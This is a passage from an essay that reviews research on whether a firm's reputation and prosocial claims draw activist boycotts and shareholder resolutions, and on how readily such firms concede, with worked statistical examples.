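Goodwill still matters, because activists won't work with just any firm. McDonnell (2021) argued in a later presentation that they need a baseline of trust and some appetite for risk, since working with a company can damage their own reputations. Other activists may criticize them for it, and they may look foolish if a scandal hits their partner's industry. McDonnell, Odziemkowska and Pontikes (2021) examined the risk of an industry scandal using the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A firm might therefore need a reasonably good reputation among activists to form an alliance, but the alliance itself seems to keep attackers away, which press releases about good works would not do.

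### A reputation can attract attacks and soften them

Every firm in the share price studies had already suffered a recall or a legal action, so those results can't show whether a good reputation makes trouble more or less likely. They are therefore compatible with King and McDonnell's finding that admired and outspoken firms face more boycotts. Godfrey himself accepts that people may hold large, well-known firms to higher standards. In the early 1990s, California regulators pursued Sears Auto Centers for consumer fraud but left most of its more than 11,000 small competitors alone.

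Both effects can occur, as they did in King's boycott data, because activists choose the targets while investors and customers decide how harshly to react.

The insurance argument also fits some campaigns better than others. A good reputation helps a firm when people are unsure whether it meant to do harm. But activists often object to something the firm has plainly chosen to do, such as drilling in the Arctic. A good reputation should therefore protect a firm more after an oil spill than during a campaign against drilling.

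Whether a firm gains or loses on balance depends on the product of two numbers:

expected loss = chance of an attack × damage per attack

Suppose an unranked firm has a 1 percent chance of a boycott that would cost it $100 million, for an expected loss of $1 million. King's results imply that a top-tier firm is twelve times as likely to be boycotted, so its expected loss is the same only if its reputation prevents 92 percent of the damage, reducing the cost of a boycott to about $8 million. If newspaper coverage exaggerates that gap and admired firms are only twice as likely to be targets, preventing half the damage would be enough. For the hedge fund campaigns, where the chance of being targeted rose from 3 to 5 percent, reputation would have to prevent 40 percent of the damage.

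Minor and Morgan's best-rated firms lost nothing on average in a recall. If the same were true of activist attacks, more frequent attacks would not add to these firms' losses. But that estimate rests on 19 recalls, and boycotts may not work the same way. Firms that merely avoided harm lost about 44 percent less than firms that did harm without doing good. Even if that difference is real, attacks 1.8 times as frequent would cancel it out.

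A firm that depends on its good name also has more goodwill to lose, so a smaller percentage loss may still cost it more money. But what the firm gains from its reputation in ordinary times, such as loyal customers, might justify the extra exposure.

Minor's study is unusual because it measures both the chance of trouble and the resulting damage, but it covers recalls rather than activist campaigns. Firms with high product ratings had fewer recalls and lost less when one happened, so they did not face a trade-off between the two. Minor put the annual chance of a recall at 0.9 percent, which makes the $1 billion saving worth about $9 million a year, not counting the benefit of having fewer recalls. At the rate of about 3 percent that Minor and Morgan reported for their sample, it would be worth about $30 million a year. For comparison, the drug company Merck reported spending $9.8 million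 on social responsibility in 2010.

Firms with high community ratings had more recalls, and their ratings did not protect them. Minor attributes the recalls to managers taking less care when they expect forgiveness, as some insured drivers do. Minor controlled for industry and several measures of firm size, but companies with many consumer products may have more to recall and more reason to seek goodwill from local communities.

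## The view that activists choose by size, harm and past response

Large companies make more prosocial claims than small ones, and activists target large companies more often. Companies that pollute heavily or sell controversial products also have more need to advertise their good works. So if activists choose targets for their size and the harm they do, firms that make prosocial claims will face more campaigns than firms that don't, even if the claims have no effect on whom activists target.

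Activists have sensible reasons to choose targets by size, harm and past response. A change at a large company affects more workers, suppliers and rivers than the same change at a small one, and smaller firms may copy it. A bad record gives activists something specific to complain about. Activists can also judge their chances better from how a company answered earlier campaigns than from its annual report.

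### How harmless claims can look dangerous

An invented example shows how strongly firm size alone can make prosocial claims appear to attract activists. A country has 200 large firms and 800 small ones, and 160 firms in each group make prosocial claims. Each year activists target 10 percent of large firms and 1 percent of small firms, regardless of their claims.

| | Firms making claims | Expected targets | Silent firms | Expected targets |
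|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 160 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Small | 160 | 1.6 | 640 | 6.4 |
| All | 320 | 17.6 | 680 | 10.4 |
| Share of group | | 5.5% | | 1.5% |

Firms that make prosocial claims face 3.6 times the risk of activist pressure that silent firms face, but the claims have no effect on that risk. Firm size confounds the comparison, because half of the firms that make claims are large, compared with only 6 percent of silent firms. The difference disappears when a researcher compares firms of the same size.

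Crude controls can still leave some of the illusion in place. Suppose 50 of the 200 large firms are giants, all of which make claims, and activists target 25 percent of the giants and 5 percent of the other 150. The average for large firms is still 10 percent. Among large firms, activists target 11.25 percent of those that make claims and 5 percent of those that don't. Claims seem to more than double the risk, even though the researcher has separated large firms from small ones.

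If activists target bad behavior, a simple comparison of firms that make prosocial claims with firms that don't can be biased in either direction. It will overstate the risk of making claims if the worst polluters make the most claims, and understate it if firms that make claims behave better than others.

Size alone is an implausible explanation for the twelvefold gap in King's boycott data. Large firms would have to be at least twelve times as likely as others to become targets, and at least twelve times as common among the most admired firms as among unranked ones, yet all the comparison firms were very large. The link that King and McDonnell found between announcements and boycotts is more open to doubt because it depends on their controls.

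### Bad records draw shareholder resolutions

Some of the best evidence that activists respond to conduct comes from shareholder resolutions. In *Understanding shareholder activism*, Rehbein, Waddock and Graves asked why some companies receive them and others do not. The manuscript of their 2004 article covers 2,944 social policy resolutions that investors filed with American companies between 1988 and 1998. South Africa was the most common subject, with 542, followed by the environment, with 483. The count includes resolutions that investors withdrew before a vote, and it does not depend on press coverage.

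Rehbein and colleagues compared the resolutions with KLD's ratings of companies in the S&P 500. Size predicted resolutions whether they measured it by employees, sales or assets. An extra 100,000 employees was associated with about 0.25 more resolutions a year, compared with an average of 0.14 per company. Profits and debt made no difference.

A company's record also mattered, at least on some subjects. For human rights, Rehbein and colleagues subtracted a company's strengths from KLD's concerns about its operations outside the United States. Each additional net concern was associated with 0.28 more human rights resolutions a year, a large effect. Companies in businesses such as tobacco, weapons and nuclear power also received more resolutions about risky products and practices. Concerns about executive pay predicted resolutions on pay, but that model explained only 2 percent of the variation.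 A poor record on diversity did not predict resolutions on corporate governance.

The human rights result is the opposite of what we would expect if activists preferred companies with good records. Rehbein and colleagues conclude that shareholder activists monitor companies and target those that may be worse than others on particular issues. Breitinger and Bonardi report that the article covers 1,944 labor and environmental resolutions and that companies with weaker social performance received significantly more of them.

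KLD's ratings may make conduct look more important to activists than it is. KLD's customers included the kind of investors who file resolutions, so raters and activists may share a view of what counts as bad conduct. KLD may also have marked a company down because activists had already criticized it. Even with these ratings, conduct did not explain differences between industries very well. Rehbein and colleagues describe transportation as the worst-rated industry and computers, cars and aerospace as the best-rated group, but only the best-rated group drew unusually many resolutions.

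Investors also target the same companies repeatedly. Tkac, an economist, studied 2,829 social resolutions filed between 1992 and 2002 and counted 566 target companies. Of these, 73 received ten or more resolutions each, which together made up at least a quarter of the total.

### Polluters and famous brands

In *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, Lenox and Eesley (2009) studied 552 US environmental campaigns against 273 firms between 1988 and 2003. They argued that activists should prefer firms with little spare cash, because a rich firm can afford lawyers and public relations staff, which make it harder to hurt.

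As Breitinger and Bonardi summarize the results, activists were less likely to target smaller and less visible firms, and belonging to a polluting industry also mattered. This fits the view that activists choose targets by size and harm. But industry is only a rough guide to harm, since careful and careless chemical companies belong to the same industry. The visibility result also doesn't clearly favor any one view, because a firm can become visible by being large, causing a disaster or advertising its good works.

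Breitinger and Bonardi tried to separate some of these factors in a study of 451 of the world's largest companies between 2006 and 2009. They used 8,054 criticisms from the media and the internet, in nine languages. For each company they recorded sales, whether it owned a top brand, whether it disclosed its carbon footprint, and whether it belonged to the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies with good sustainability ratings.

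Owning a top brand raised the chance of criticism in a given year by 17 percentage points. Multiplying a company's sales by about 2.7 raised that chance by 14 points. Membership in the sustainability index raised it by 5 points after controlling for size, but that estimate was only weakly significant. Membership made no significant difference to the chance of severe criticism.

Carbon disclosure is the closest thing in the study to a prosocial claim, and it had no significant effect on criticism of either kind. That counts against the liability view, although a carbon report is much less promotional than an advertising campaign. The study also measured criticism rather than organized campaigns, which are relatively few, and Breitinger and Bonardi didn't test whether criticism leads to campaigns.

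### Most companies that used sweatshops escaped attention

The anti-sweatshop movement of the 1990s is a useful test because so many companies had the same problem. According to Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014), activists could credibly have accused nearly all large clothing firms of benefiting from sweatshops, but they singled out only a few. Bartley and Child tried to find out why in *Shaming the Corporation* (2014).

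The study covered 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies from 1993 to 2000, including those that no one campaigned against. Its record of campaigns came from 1,467 articles, mostly in two trade journals, *Bobbin* and *Women's Wear Daily*. A check of nine newspapers for selected years found that they had covered only a quarter of the target companies in 1994 and half in 1996, so studies that rely on newspapers to identify boycotts may be missing many of them.

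Activists targeted about 40 of the 151 companies at least once, and 60 percent of those in more than one year. Larger companies were more likely targets. Being a leading advertiser or owning a celebrated brand more than doubled a company's odds of being targeted. A good reputation among executives and analysts, as measured by Fortune, multiplied the odds by nearly 2.5. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so for rare events they are close to the chance itself. Past targets were also more likely to be targeted again.

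Bartley and Child measured a company's links to social responsibility by whether it had a charitable foundation and whether it appeared in the Domini 400, a stock index of companies that KLD judged to have good social and environmental records. Both links were more common among the targets. But once they accounted for size, branding and reputation, neither had a statistically significant effect, the same pattern as in the invented example.

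So the study supports the liability view on reputation and the rival view on claims. The second result is less certain because a moderate effect could easily go undetected with only about 40 targets, and a foundation or a place in an index is a weak proxy for a public promise. In a separate analysis of combinations of traits, the firms most likely to become major targets were large, heavily branded, well regarded and linked to social responsibility in both ways. A few large companies with such links but no heavy branding escaped attention. Links to good causes may therefore increase the exposure of famous brands but protect some other firms.

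Activists used companies' prosocial claims against them when they could. Phillips-Van Heusen, a shirt maker, faced particular scrutiny over a factory in Guatemala because its chief executive sat on the board of Human Rights Watch. One activist wrote that hypocrites are "far more interesting than mere wrongdoers". Bartley told Stanford Social Innovation Review that a company makes a poor target if it is little known, has little or no business reputation and has never promised to improve the world. The statistical results support the first two factors better than the third.

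The results also count against the idea that activists simply pursue the worst offenders. Tultex, a sportswear company, bought shirts from a dark and cramped factory in Aguascalientes, Mexico, where wages and hours were much like those at a nearby factory that made jeans for Liz Claiborne. Activists pressed Liz Claiborne over its suppliers in Central America but ignored Tultex, which spent little on its brand and had a poor reputation in the business world. Heavy reliance on foreign factories did not make companies in general more likely targets, though it seemed to matter for brands that also had their own factories.

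Harm probably matters most when companies differ in how much they cause. Only some of the companies in the resolution data had serious human rights problems, and investors targeted those companies. In the clothing industry, almost every large company had similar suppliers, so activists needed some other reason to choose one over another.

### Different activists use different tactics

The boycott and resolution studies may have different findings because they cover different activists. Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox (2016), in *Through the mud or in the boardroom*, compared the tactics of several types of activist group. Social movement organizations, such as environmental groups, relied on boycotts and protests. Religious groups and activist investors relied more on lawsuits and shareholder votes. Boycotts and protests drew more media attention, while lawsuits and votes were associated with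 investors seeing the company as risky.

A group that calls a boycott needs public attention, so a famous and admired company is a good target. An investor who files a resolution is guaranteed the managers' attention but has to convince other shareholders, to whom evidence of a real problem matters more than a company's fame. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of religious investors, often filed more than half of the social resolutions that Rehbein and colleagues counted. Its members may have cared more about a company's record than a group that depends on press coverage would.

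This is an inference, because Eesley and colleagues' main finding is about which groups use which tactics, not which firms they prefer. Bartley and Child's study of the sweatshop campaigns offers some evidence against it, because lawsuits and other tactics followed much the same pattern, with large companies and past targets facing more of both. But if the inference is right, one company could be exposed to boycotts because people admire it, while a competitor faces resolutions because of its labor record.

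### The most receptive and the most resistant firms

A firm's past responses to activists may better predict whether it will be targeted than anything it says about itself. McDonnell and colleagues followed 300 large firms over fifteen years and compared how each had responded to earlier challenges with how often activists targeted it again.

Receptive firms attract activists because they are likely to concede. But resistant firms can also be good targets, because a company that refuses every request makes people angry enough to join a campaign. McDonnell and colleagues argue that firms between the receptive and the resistant therefore face the least pressure.

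Studies that test only for a steady rise or fall in risk can miss a pattern like this. If activists targeted 6 percent of receptive firms, 2 percent of neutral firms and 6 percent of resistant ones, there would be no overall trend, even though firms at both extremes faced three times the risk of neutral firms. This may be one reason why research on whether activists prefer soft targets has been inconclusive.

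Past concessions also complicate the argument that prosocial claims attract activists, because a company that gives in often announces its new policy in a press release about its responsibility. If activists return, they may be responding to the concession rather than the press release. Earlier campaigns can also make a firm more receptive to activists, which makes cause and effect harder to separate.

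Activists often attack firms that resist them, which is a problem for the simplest version of the liability view. A company that makes no prosocial claims may still attract a campaign by being stubborn. Keeping quiet would then offer little protection to a firm that activists already regard as an enemy.

### British companies that lead their industries

Amer and Bonardi (2023), in *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks*, studied what companies do after activists attack a competitor. A company that improves its own environmental conduct might deter an attack or make one less harmful, which they call the "reputational damage mitigation" effect. But the improvement might also make the company stand out and become a more attractive target, which they call the "target enhancing" effect.

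They expected the balance to depend on a company's position in its industry. A company with a very poor record gains little from a first improvement, because few people will believe it is sincere. One in the middle is more credible and gains more. One at the top gains hardly any further protection by improving, and if it is caught doing something questionable, its hypocrisy makes a good news story. They therefore predicted that only companies in the middle would respond to an attack on a competitor.

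Amer and Bonardi tested this on the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, using environmental scores from 0 to 100 for 2001 to 2011. Their record of attacks came from the Ethical Consumer Research Association, a British consumer group. It includes critical reports as well as boycotts and campaigns, so it covers more than targeting in the strict sense.

| Position within industry | Attacks, relative to bottom third | Change in score two years after an attack on a competitor |
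|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | 1.0 | +1.0 (not significant) |
| Middle third | 2.2 | +5.8 |
| Top third | 4.1 | −0.05 (not significant) |

The changes in score match the prediction. The estimate for the middle third is imprecise, plausibly anywhere from 1.9 to 9.7 points, but even 1.9 points would be a real improvement resulting from an attack on another company. The result for the bottom third is less reliable because it comes from only 50 companies.

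Activists attacked the best performers about four times as often as the worst, which looks like strong support for the liability view. Amer and Bonardi interpret the attack rates as evidence for the target enhancing effect. But the rates are simple averages with no apparent adjustment for size, and larger companies in the sample had better scores and also faced more attacks. Sales had a correlation of 0.26 with environmental score and 0.36 with attacks.

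Controlling for sales using those figures reduces the correlation between environmental score and attacks from 0.24 to about 0.16, or by roughly a third. Better measures of size might reduce it further, because a few giant companies dominate the sales figures. Size seems unlikely to explain the whole correlation, but the fourfold gap probably overstates how much good performance attracts attacks.

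In *Firms, Activist Attacks, and the Forward-Looking Management of Reputational Risks*, the research center E4S summarizes the same research as showing that environmental activists target the most visible firms. That reading is closer to the third view than to Amer and Bonardi's own, and the raw attack rates are compatible with both.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. According to Baron, many companies began to regulate themselves because activists had found ways to threaten them through their suppliers and distributors. The response of the middle third is an example. A company that knows it is a likely target may improve its conduct before a campaign begins, and its good record will then look like the reason for the campaign.

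The scores also measure environmental performance, and a company could earn a high score without advertising its performance. Even a perfect adjustment for size would therefore not show whether prominent claims attract activist pressure.

### Changing the claims and nothing else

Activists sometimes say they targeted a company because of its prosocial claims. In 2002 Deborah James of Global Exchange, a human rights group, explained why it had chosen Starbucks for its fair trade coffee campaign. The company called itself socially responsible, and James said this "opens the door for us to target them". But Starbucks was also a famous brand with cafés across the country, so Global Exchange might have chosen it even if it had made no such claim.

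The most convincing evidence would come from firms whose claims changed while their size and conduct stayed the same. For example, a new law might make companies in one country withdraw vague environmental advertising while their factories ran as before. Researchers could compare the change in the share of those companies facing a campaign with the change among similar companies elsewhere. If the share fell from 5 to 3 percent where the advertising stopped, and from 5 to 4.5 percent elsewhere, withdrawing the claims would account for about 1.5 percentage points of the 2-point fall.

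Researchers can learn very little from a company that stops making prosocial claims because activists are already criticizing it, since the criticism may bring a campaign whatever the company says. They could learn more from a company that stops because a new chief executive dislikes publicity, provided that the executive did not also cut spending on pollution control. They would need to check conduct with emissions data or factory inspections rather than ratings, which may reward companies for what they disclose.

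Such a study would need about 1,100 observations in each group, each covering one company for one year, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the annual risk of a campaign from 2 to 4 percent. Repeated observations of the same company provide less information than the same number of observations of different companies. Bartley and Child studied 151 companies over eight years, and only some of those companies had any link to social responsibility.

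Researchers could also check whether any extra pressure concerns the subject of the claim. If advertising merely makes a company better known, pressure should rise on other subjects as well.

An experiment could hold size and conduct constant. Researchers could show campaign staff pairs of company profiles with the same sales, emissions and history of concessions, add a public pledge to one profile chosen at random, and ask which company the staff would target. Staff might choose differently when real money and publicity are at stake, so researchers could compare their answers with the lists of companies that activist groups considered and rejected before real campaigns.

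## Do firms with strong reputations concede more readily?

Firms with strong reputations may not concede to activists more readily than other firms. The best-known study of which firms concede reports a finding about firms that had recently lost some of their reputation, though it is often cited as evidence that reputable firms concede easily.

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, examined why some boycotted companies concede and others don't. The sample was boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. About one in four won some concession.

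The "political mediation" in the title is the idea that a protest's success depends on its circumstances as well as its strength. A boycott threatens a company's sales and reputation, and press coverage makes customers, investors and employees aware of that threat. Companies whose sales or reputation have recently fallen are less able to ignore it, so King expected press coverage to matter most for them.

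The results broadly agreed. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received heavy coverage, and coverage had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had declined. King also found that boycotts were more successful against companies with falling sales. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 percent of companies concede when coverage is light. Heavy coverage might raise that to 30 percent among companies with a stable reputation and to 50 percent among those whose reputation has recently declined.

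Lost sales seem to play a small part in whether firms concede. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), King says that a typical boycott has little effect on revenue, partly because the people who join it may never have been customers. For example, animal rights activists who boycott KFC probably didn't buy much fried chicken before the boycott.

The link between coverage and concession may not be entirely causal. Large, well-organized groups attract more coverage, and they may also be better negotiators. Reporters may follow a boycott more closely when the company seems about to give way. But a company that concedes within days ends the story before many articles appear, which would make coverage look less effective than it is.

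### A falling reputation is not a high one

Reason's *People Are Calling for Fans to Boycott the L.A. Clippers* quotes King as arguing that companies "struggling to maintain their previously positive reputations" are more likely to concede. Such a company was once well regarded and may still be, but it concedes because its reputation is declining.

King's finding suggests that a company whose score on Fortune's ten-point scale fell from 8.5 to 7.5 in a year will be more responsive to a well-publicized boycott than one that stayed at 8.5. So will a company that fell from 6 to 5, although the company that stayed at 8.5 is the most admired of the three.

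The effects of a high ranking and of a decline in ranking are easy to confuse because the two tend to occur together. A company at the top of a ranking has further to fall, and if an unusually good year helped it get there, it will probably slip back the next year. A company that Fortune has never ranked can't fall in the ranking, and 38 percent of the boycotted companies in King's 2011 article were unranked. So even if only declines affect whether companies concede, highly ranked companies could appear somewhat more willing to concede.

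The abstract of King's 2008 article mentions declines in reputation but not its level, so it leaves open whether admired firms concede more often than others. Even a direct comparison would be imprecise, because about 37 of the 177 boycott targets in the 2011 article were in the top tier. If nine of those firms, about a quarter, conceded, that would be compatible with a true rate between about 13 and 40 percent. Admired firms could concede much more or much less often than others without the difference showing up in a sample of this size.

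Admired firms might concede more often because boycotts of top-tier firms attract several times as much coverage, and coverage makes concession more likely. But the extra coverage came to only a story or two, which may be too little to matter. Admired firms may also be better at holding out under the same amount of coverage, because investors trust them at first and they have other ways to defend their image.

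### Should an admired firm give in early?

In 2011, King advised highly ranked companies to concede early. According to the Kellogg School, people think these companies' profits depend more on their reputations, so they have a stronger incentive to settle a dispute quickly. Companies with low or middling reputations have less to lose by letting a boycott continue.

The share price results in King's article give some support to this advice. On a day of further coverage, with everything else at its average, the target's return was slightly positive, at 0.37 percent. But when earlier coverage was the heaviest in the data rather than average, the return on such a day was 2.77 percentage points lower. A company that concedes before coverage builds up could avoid most of that drop.

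Suppose heavy coverage would cost a $20 billion company 3 percent of its value, or $600 million. If an obscure company has a 10 percent chance of attracting such coverage by refusing to concede, the expected cost of refusing is $60 million. For an equally large admired company with a 30 percent chance, it is $180 million. A demand that would cost $100 million to meet is then worth accepting for the admired company but not for the obscure one. This calculation ignores the possibility, raised by Baron and Diermeier's model, that a quick concession will encourage other activists.

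King has since given different advice. In 2017, after a run of political boycotts of companies such as Pepsi and Uber, King told Northwestern IPR that targeted companies might do better to "wait it out", because the public could no longer pay attention to any one controversy for long. By 2021, according to CorpComms Magazine's *It's time to talk to the activists*, King was urging companies to engage with activists. These positions don't necessarily conflict, since waiting makes sense if coverage will soon fade, and talking to activists early may prevent a boycott.

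None of this shows what admired companies do in practice. If they usually conceded early, there would be little need to advise them to do so.

### Answering a boycott with good news

A boycotted company can also try to repair its image without changing the policy that activists object to. McDonnell and King studied this response in their 2013 article by counting companies' press releases about good causes. Their sample included 221 boycott targets, with a company counted once for each boycott it faced.

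In the six months after a boycott began, these companies issued an average of 3.37 prosocial press releases, compared with 2.42 in the six months before. Their output of other press releases did not change significantly. To check for a general trend, McDonnell and King matched each target with a company that was not boycotted. For each target, they randomly drew three companies in the same Fortune tier from the 500 largest public companies, then chose the one with the closest earlier number of prosocial claims. The matched companies' average fell slightly, from 2.61 to about 2.4. Using a regression to allow for that trend, they estimate that the boycotted companies' rate of claims was about 58 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

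The extra claims were much like the old ones. They were not longer than the old ones or more likely to announce a donation or a partnership, and the donations were no larger. Companies seem to have responded by doing more of the public relations work they already did.

McDonnell and King also concluded that boycotted companies increased their prosocial claims more if they had better reputations or had made more such claims before the boycott. Both findings are weaker than the finding that boycotts lead to more claims.

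McDonnell and King report that top-tier companies made claims at a rate 30 percent higher than middle-tier ones. But the coefficient in their main model, 0.09, implies a difference of only about 9 percent between neighboring tiers and is not significant in the usual two-sided test (standard error 0.056). The pattern is clearer among companies that had made no claims before the boycott, where each step up in tier raised the rate by about 23 percent. The difference shrank as the number of earlier claims rose, and it disappeared at around six. Beyond that point, the most admired companies were the least likely to respond with a burst of claims. McDonnell and King think managers at these companies felt that past good works already protected them. The managers may also have doubted that more claims would achieve much.

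The result for earlier claims has a more basic problem. The model predicts how many claims a company makes after a boycott, not how much that number rises. A company that regularly issues ten such press releases in six months will probably issue many in the next six, with or without a boycott. McDonnell and King estimate that an unranked company with ten earlier claims had nearly a 70 percent chance of making at least four afterward, against less than 1 percent for an unranked company with none. But a company that goes from ten claims to four has cut back by more than half. The estimates show that companies that made many claims before a boycott tend to keep making them, but they are little evidence of which companies react most strongly to one.

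### Do claims replace concessions?

McDonnell and King present prosocial claims as an alternative to conceding. A concession implies that the activists had a point, while a press release about a scholarship fund improves the company's image without acknowledging them. In an earlier version of the paper, they gave the example of Walmart donating to communities after protests against its new stores, although the protesters had not asked for donations.

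Burger King's response to the 1990 boycott over television violence was similar. After two months the company paid for advertisements in national newspapers declaring its support for "traditional American values on television", according to King. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem on his tooth. Toyota conceded by withdrawing the advertisement, and at the same time announced plans to do more business with minority-owned firms and to raise its spending on minority programs by 35 percent.

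The 2013 study can't show which pattern is more common, because it does not compare the companies that conceded with those that refused. The average increase was just under one press release per company. That would require nearly four extra releases per company if only the quarter or so that conceded were responsible, or about 1.25 if only the refusers were. Changes at individual companies ranged from 12 fewer releases to 17 more, so either is possible.

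Concessions and prosocial claims both became more common as press coverage grew. Worried companies may do both, or some may concede while others make claims instead. If claims often replace concessions, admired firms might be able to resist activists' demands despite the extra coverage, because they already have a good image and reminding people of it is usually cheaper than changing a policy.

Press releases may still lead to real changes later. McDonnell and King argue that a company that keeps presenting itself as responsible can gradually change in character.

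### How repeated pressure changes a firm

McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, tested whether pressure makes companies more open to activists over time. They randomly chose 300 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 at some point between 1993 and 2009. They recorded every boycott of these companies that they could find in news reports and press releases, and every shareholder resolution on a social issue. Of the 210 boycotts, 22.4 percent ended in a concession, close to King's earlier figure.

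Their measure of receptiveness came from the resolutions. A company can respond to one in three ways. It can agree to the request, in which case the shareholders withdraw the resolution, as happened in 2003 when Gillette accepted a proposal on environmental risk. It can let shareholders vote. Or it can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, for permission to leave the resolution off the ballot. McDonnell and colleagues combined a year's responses into a score from −1 to 1. If P is the number of resolutions the company agreed to, N the number it challenged at the SEC and V the total, the formula amounts to:

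receptiveness = (larger of P and N) × (P − N) ÷ V²

A company that accepts one resolution and puts another to a vote scores 0.25 (1 × 1 ÷ 4), while one that challenges every resolution scores −1.

The first of the argument's two steps is that companies under pressure adopt what McDonnell and colleagues call social management devices, such as an annual report on corporate social responsibility or a board committee on the subject. Each additional boycott or resolution in a year raised a company's odds of starting to publish a report the next year by about 16 percent, and its odds of setting up a committee by about 26 percent.

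The second step is that these devices make a company more receptive. A report gives activists information they can use, and directors on a committee may take the blame if something goes wrong. McDonnell and colleagues compared 121 cases of adoption with 121 companies that were about as likely to adopt a device but did not. The adopters' score rose by 0.232 relative to the others from the year before adoption to the year after. That is about half a standard deviation, or roughly the effect of accepting one of two resolutions instead of putting both to a vote. The difference was still 0.212 four years after adoption.

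Most of that difference came from the comparison companies, whose score fell by 0.147, while the adopters' score rose by only about 0.085. The devices may therefore have done more to keep companies from becoming hostile to activists than to make them friendly.

Nike is the study's main example. For years it denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories. After protests at more than 40 universities, it adopted a code of conduct in 1999 and carried out over 600 factory audits in the next five years. In 2001 it published its first social responsibility report and set up a board committee. By the time of the study, it had agreed to all but two of the social resolutions that shareholders had submitted over twenty years.

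Few companies faced nearly as much pressure as Nike, and for most the process would be slow. Over 4,730 company-years, 77 companies began publishing reports, a rate of about 1.6 percent a year. One extra challenge would raise that rate to about 1.9 percent, and ten would raise it to about 7 percent. In the comparison of adopters and non-adopters, the number of challenges had almost no direct association with receptiveness, so the argument that pressure makes companies more receptive depends on the effect of the reports and committees.

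Managers may also decide to cooperate with activists and then publish a report as one result of that decision. McDonnell and colleagues checked whether adopters' KLD ratings improved at the same time and found that they did not. But those ratings are an imperfect guide to what companies do, and probably a worse guide to what managers intend.

This study offers some support for the idea that companies that make prosocial claims concede more readily, because a social responsibility report is partly a prosocial claim. It offers much less support for the idea that companies with strong reputations do, since Fortune's admired list included 65 percent of the receptive companies and 67 percent of the resistant ones.

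### Firms that settle before a boycott

The resolution data include cases where a company agreed to a resolution before the annual meeting. Boycott studies miss similar early concessions, because if a company agrees to a private demand before anyone calls a boycott, there is no boycott to study.

Activists often turn to boycotts because talks have failed or never started. A co-organizer of a 1991 boycott of the department store chain Carson Pirie Scott said that activists use the tactic when they can't "sit down and discuss more meaningful change within the organization". King similarly notes that most boycotts would not happen if a company had insiders willing to arrange negotiations. A list of boycotts therefore mostly includes companies that had already refused, or had never been willing to talk.

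This can be misleading. Suppose activists privately make demands of 100 firms that make prosocial claims and 100 that don't, and boycott every firm that refuses.

| | Firms making claims | Silent firms |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a private demand | 100 | 100 |
| Settle quietly | 50 | 10 |
| Face a boycott | 50 | 90 |
| Concede after the boycott | 10 | 27 |
| Concession rate in the public record | 20% | 30% |
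| True concession rate | 60% | 37% |

Firms that make prosocial claims concede far more often than silent firms, but half of them settled before there was anything for newspapers to report. The remaining firms were the more stubborn ones, and only 10 of the 50 boycotts against them succeeded, compared with 27 of 90 against silent firms. A researcher relying on newspapers would therefore wrongly conclude that firms making claims are less likely to concede.

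Across both groups, 37 of the 140 boycotts (26 percent) succeed. That is close to the real figure of one in four, yet activists in the example win concessions from nearly half of the firms they approach. The one-in-four figure is therefore weak evidence of how often companies give in to activists overall.

Newspaper coverage can also distort the comparison if it leaves out weak boycotts of obscure firms. Suppose strong boycotts win concessions 40 percent of the time and weak ones 10 percent, whatever the target's reputation, and that half of all boycotts are strong. If newspapers report every boycott of an admired firm but only the strong boycotts of obscure firms, the recorded concession rate will be 25 percent for admired firms and 40 percent for obscure ones. Admired firms will appear less willing to concede, even though reputation has no effect in this example.

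### Which way the studies probably err

Both problems would make boycott studies understate how readily admired and outspoken firms concede. Even if admired firms gave in to boycotts no more often than others, they could still concede more often overall, because more of them might have settled privately. McDonnell and King's data also leave out any company that settled a dispute quietly and then publicized the new policy, so prosocial claims may look more like a substitute for concessions than they are.

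Some errors have the opposite effect and overstate how readily firms with strong reputations concede. A company that cares about its image is likely to publicize any concession, however small, while a silent one may change its policy without telling anyone. Researchers who rely on news reports would then count too many concessions by the first company and too few by the second. Quiet settlements may also be weaker than those won through a public fight, since outsiders can't check them. In the invented example, the firms making claims would lose their lead if 23 of their 50 settlements turned out to be empty promises. The resolution data have a similar problem, because a withdrawn resolution counts as a success for the activists even if the company promised very little.

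The boycott studies probably understate how readily firms that make prosocial claims concede. Some evidence suggests that these firms settle more often in private, since companies that adopted social responsibility reports or committees then accepted more resolutions than similar companies that did not. There is no comparable evidence for firms with strong reputations. Admired companies were about as common among those that fought resolutions as among those that accepted them.

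## Is a broken promise punished more than no promise?

If two factories leak the same chemical into the same river, but only one owner had promised to keep the river clean, the hypocrisy penalty is any extra punishment that owner suffers because of the promise. King and McDonnell's first explanation for their boycott results depends on this penalty, since they argue that a reputation for responsibility makes misconduct more damaging. If people punish only the leak, a promise may still attract attention, but breaking it does the firm no additional harm.

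### Why people dislike hypocrites

Jillian Jordan and colleagues proposed in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites* (2017) that people resent hypocrites for deceiving them. When a person condemns a bad act, listeners take it as a sign that the person doesn't do it, so hypocrites gain a good reputation they don't deserve. This would explain why people think worse of someone who condemns cheating and then cheats than of other cheats, even though the hypocrite does no more harm.

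The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five studies in which Jordan and colleagues tested this false-signaling account. In the first, 619 people read stories about possible wrongdoing, such as a runner taking performance-enhancing drugs or a student cheating on a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the behavior, but only if they didn't know how the character actually behaved. The second study found that condemning the behavior did more for a character's reputation than directly denying it. In the third, people thought less of characters who illegally downloaded music after condemning the practice than of those who did so after denying that they did it.

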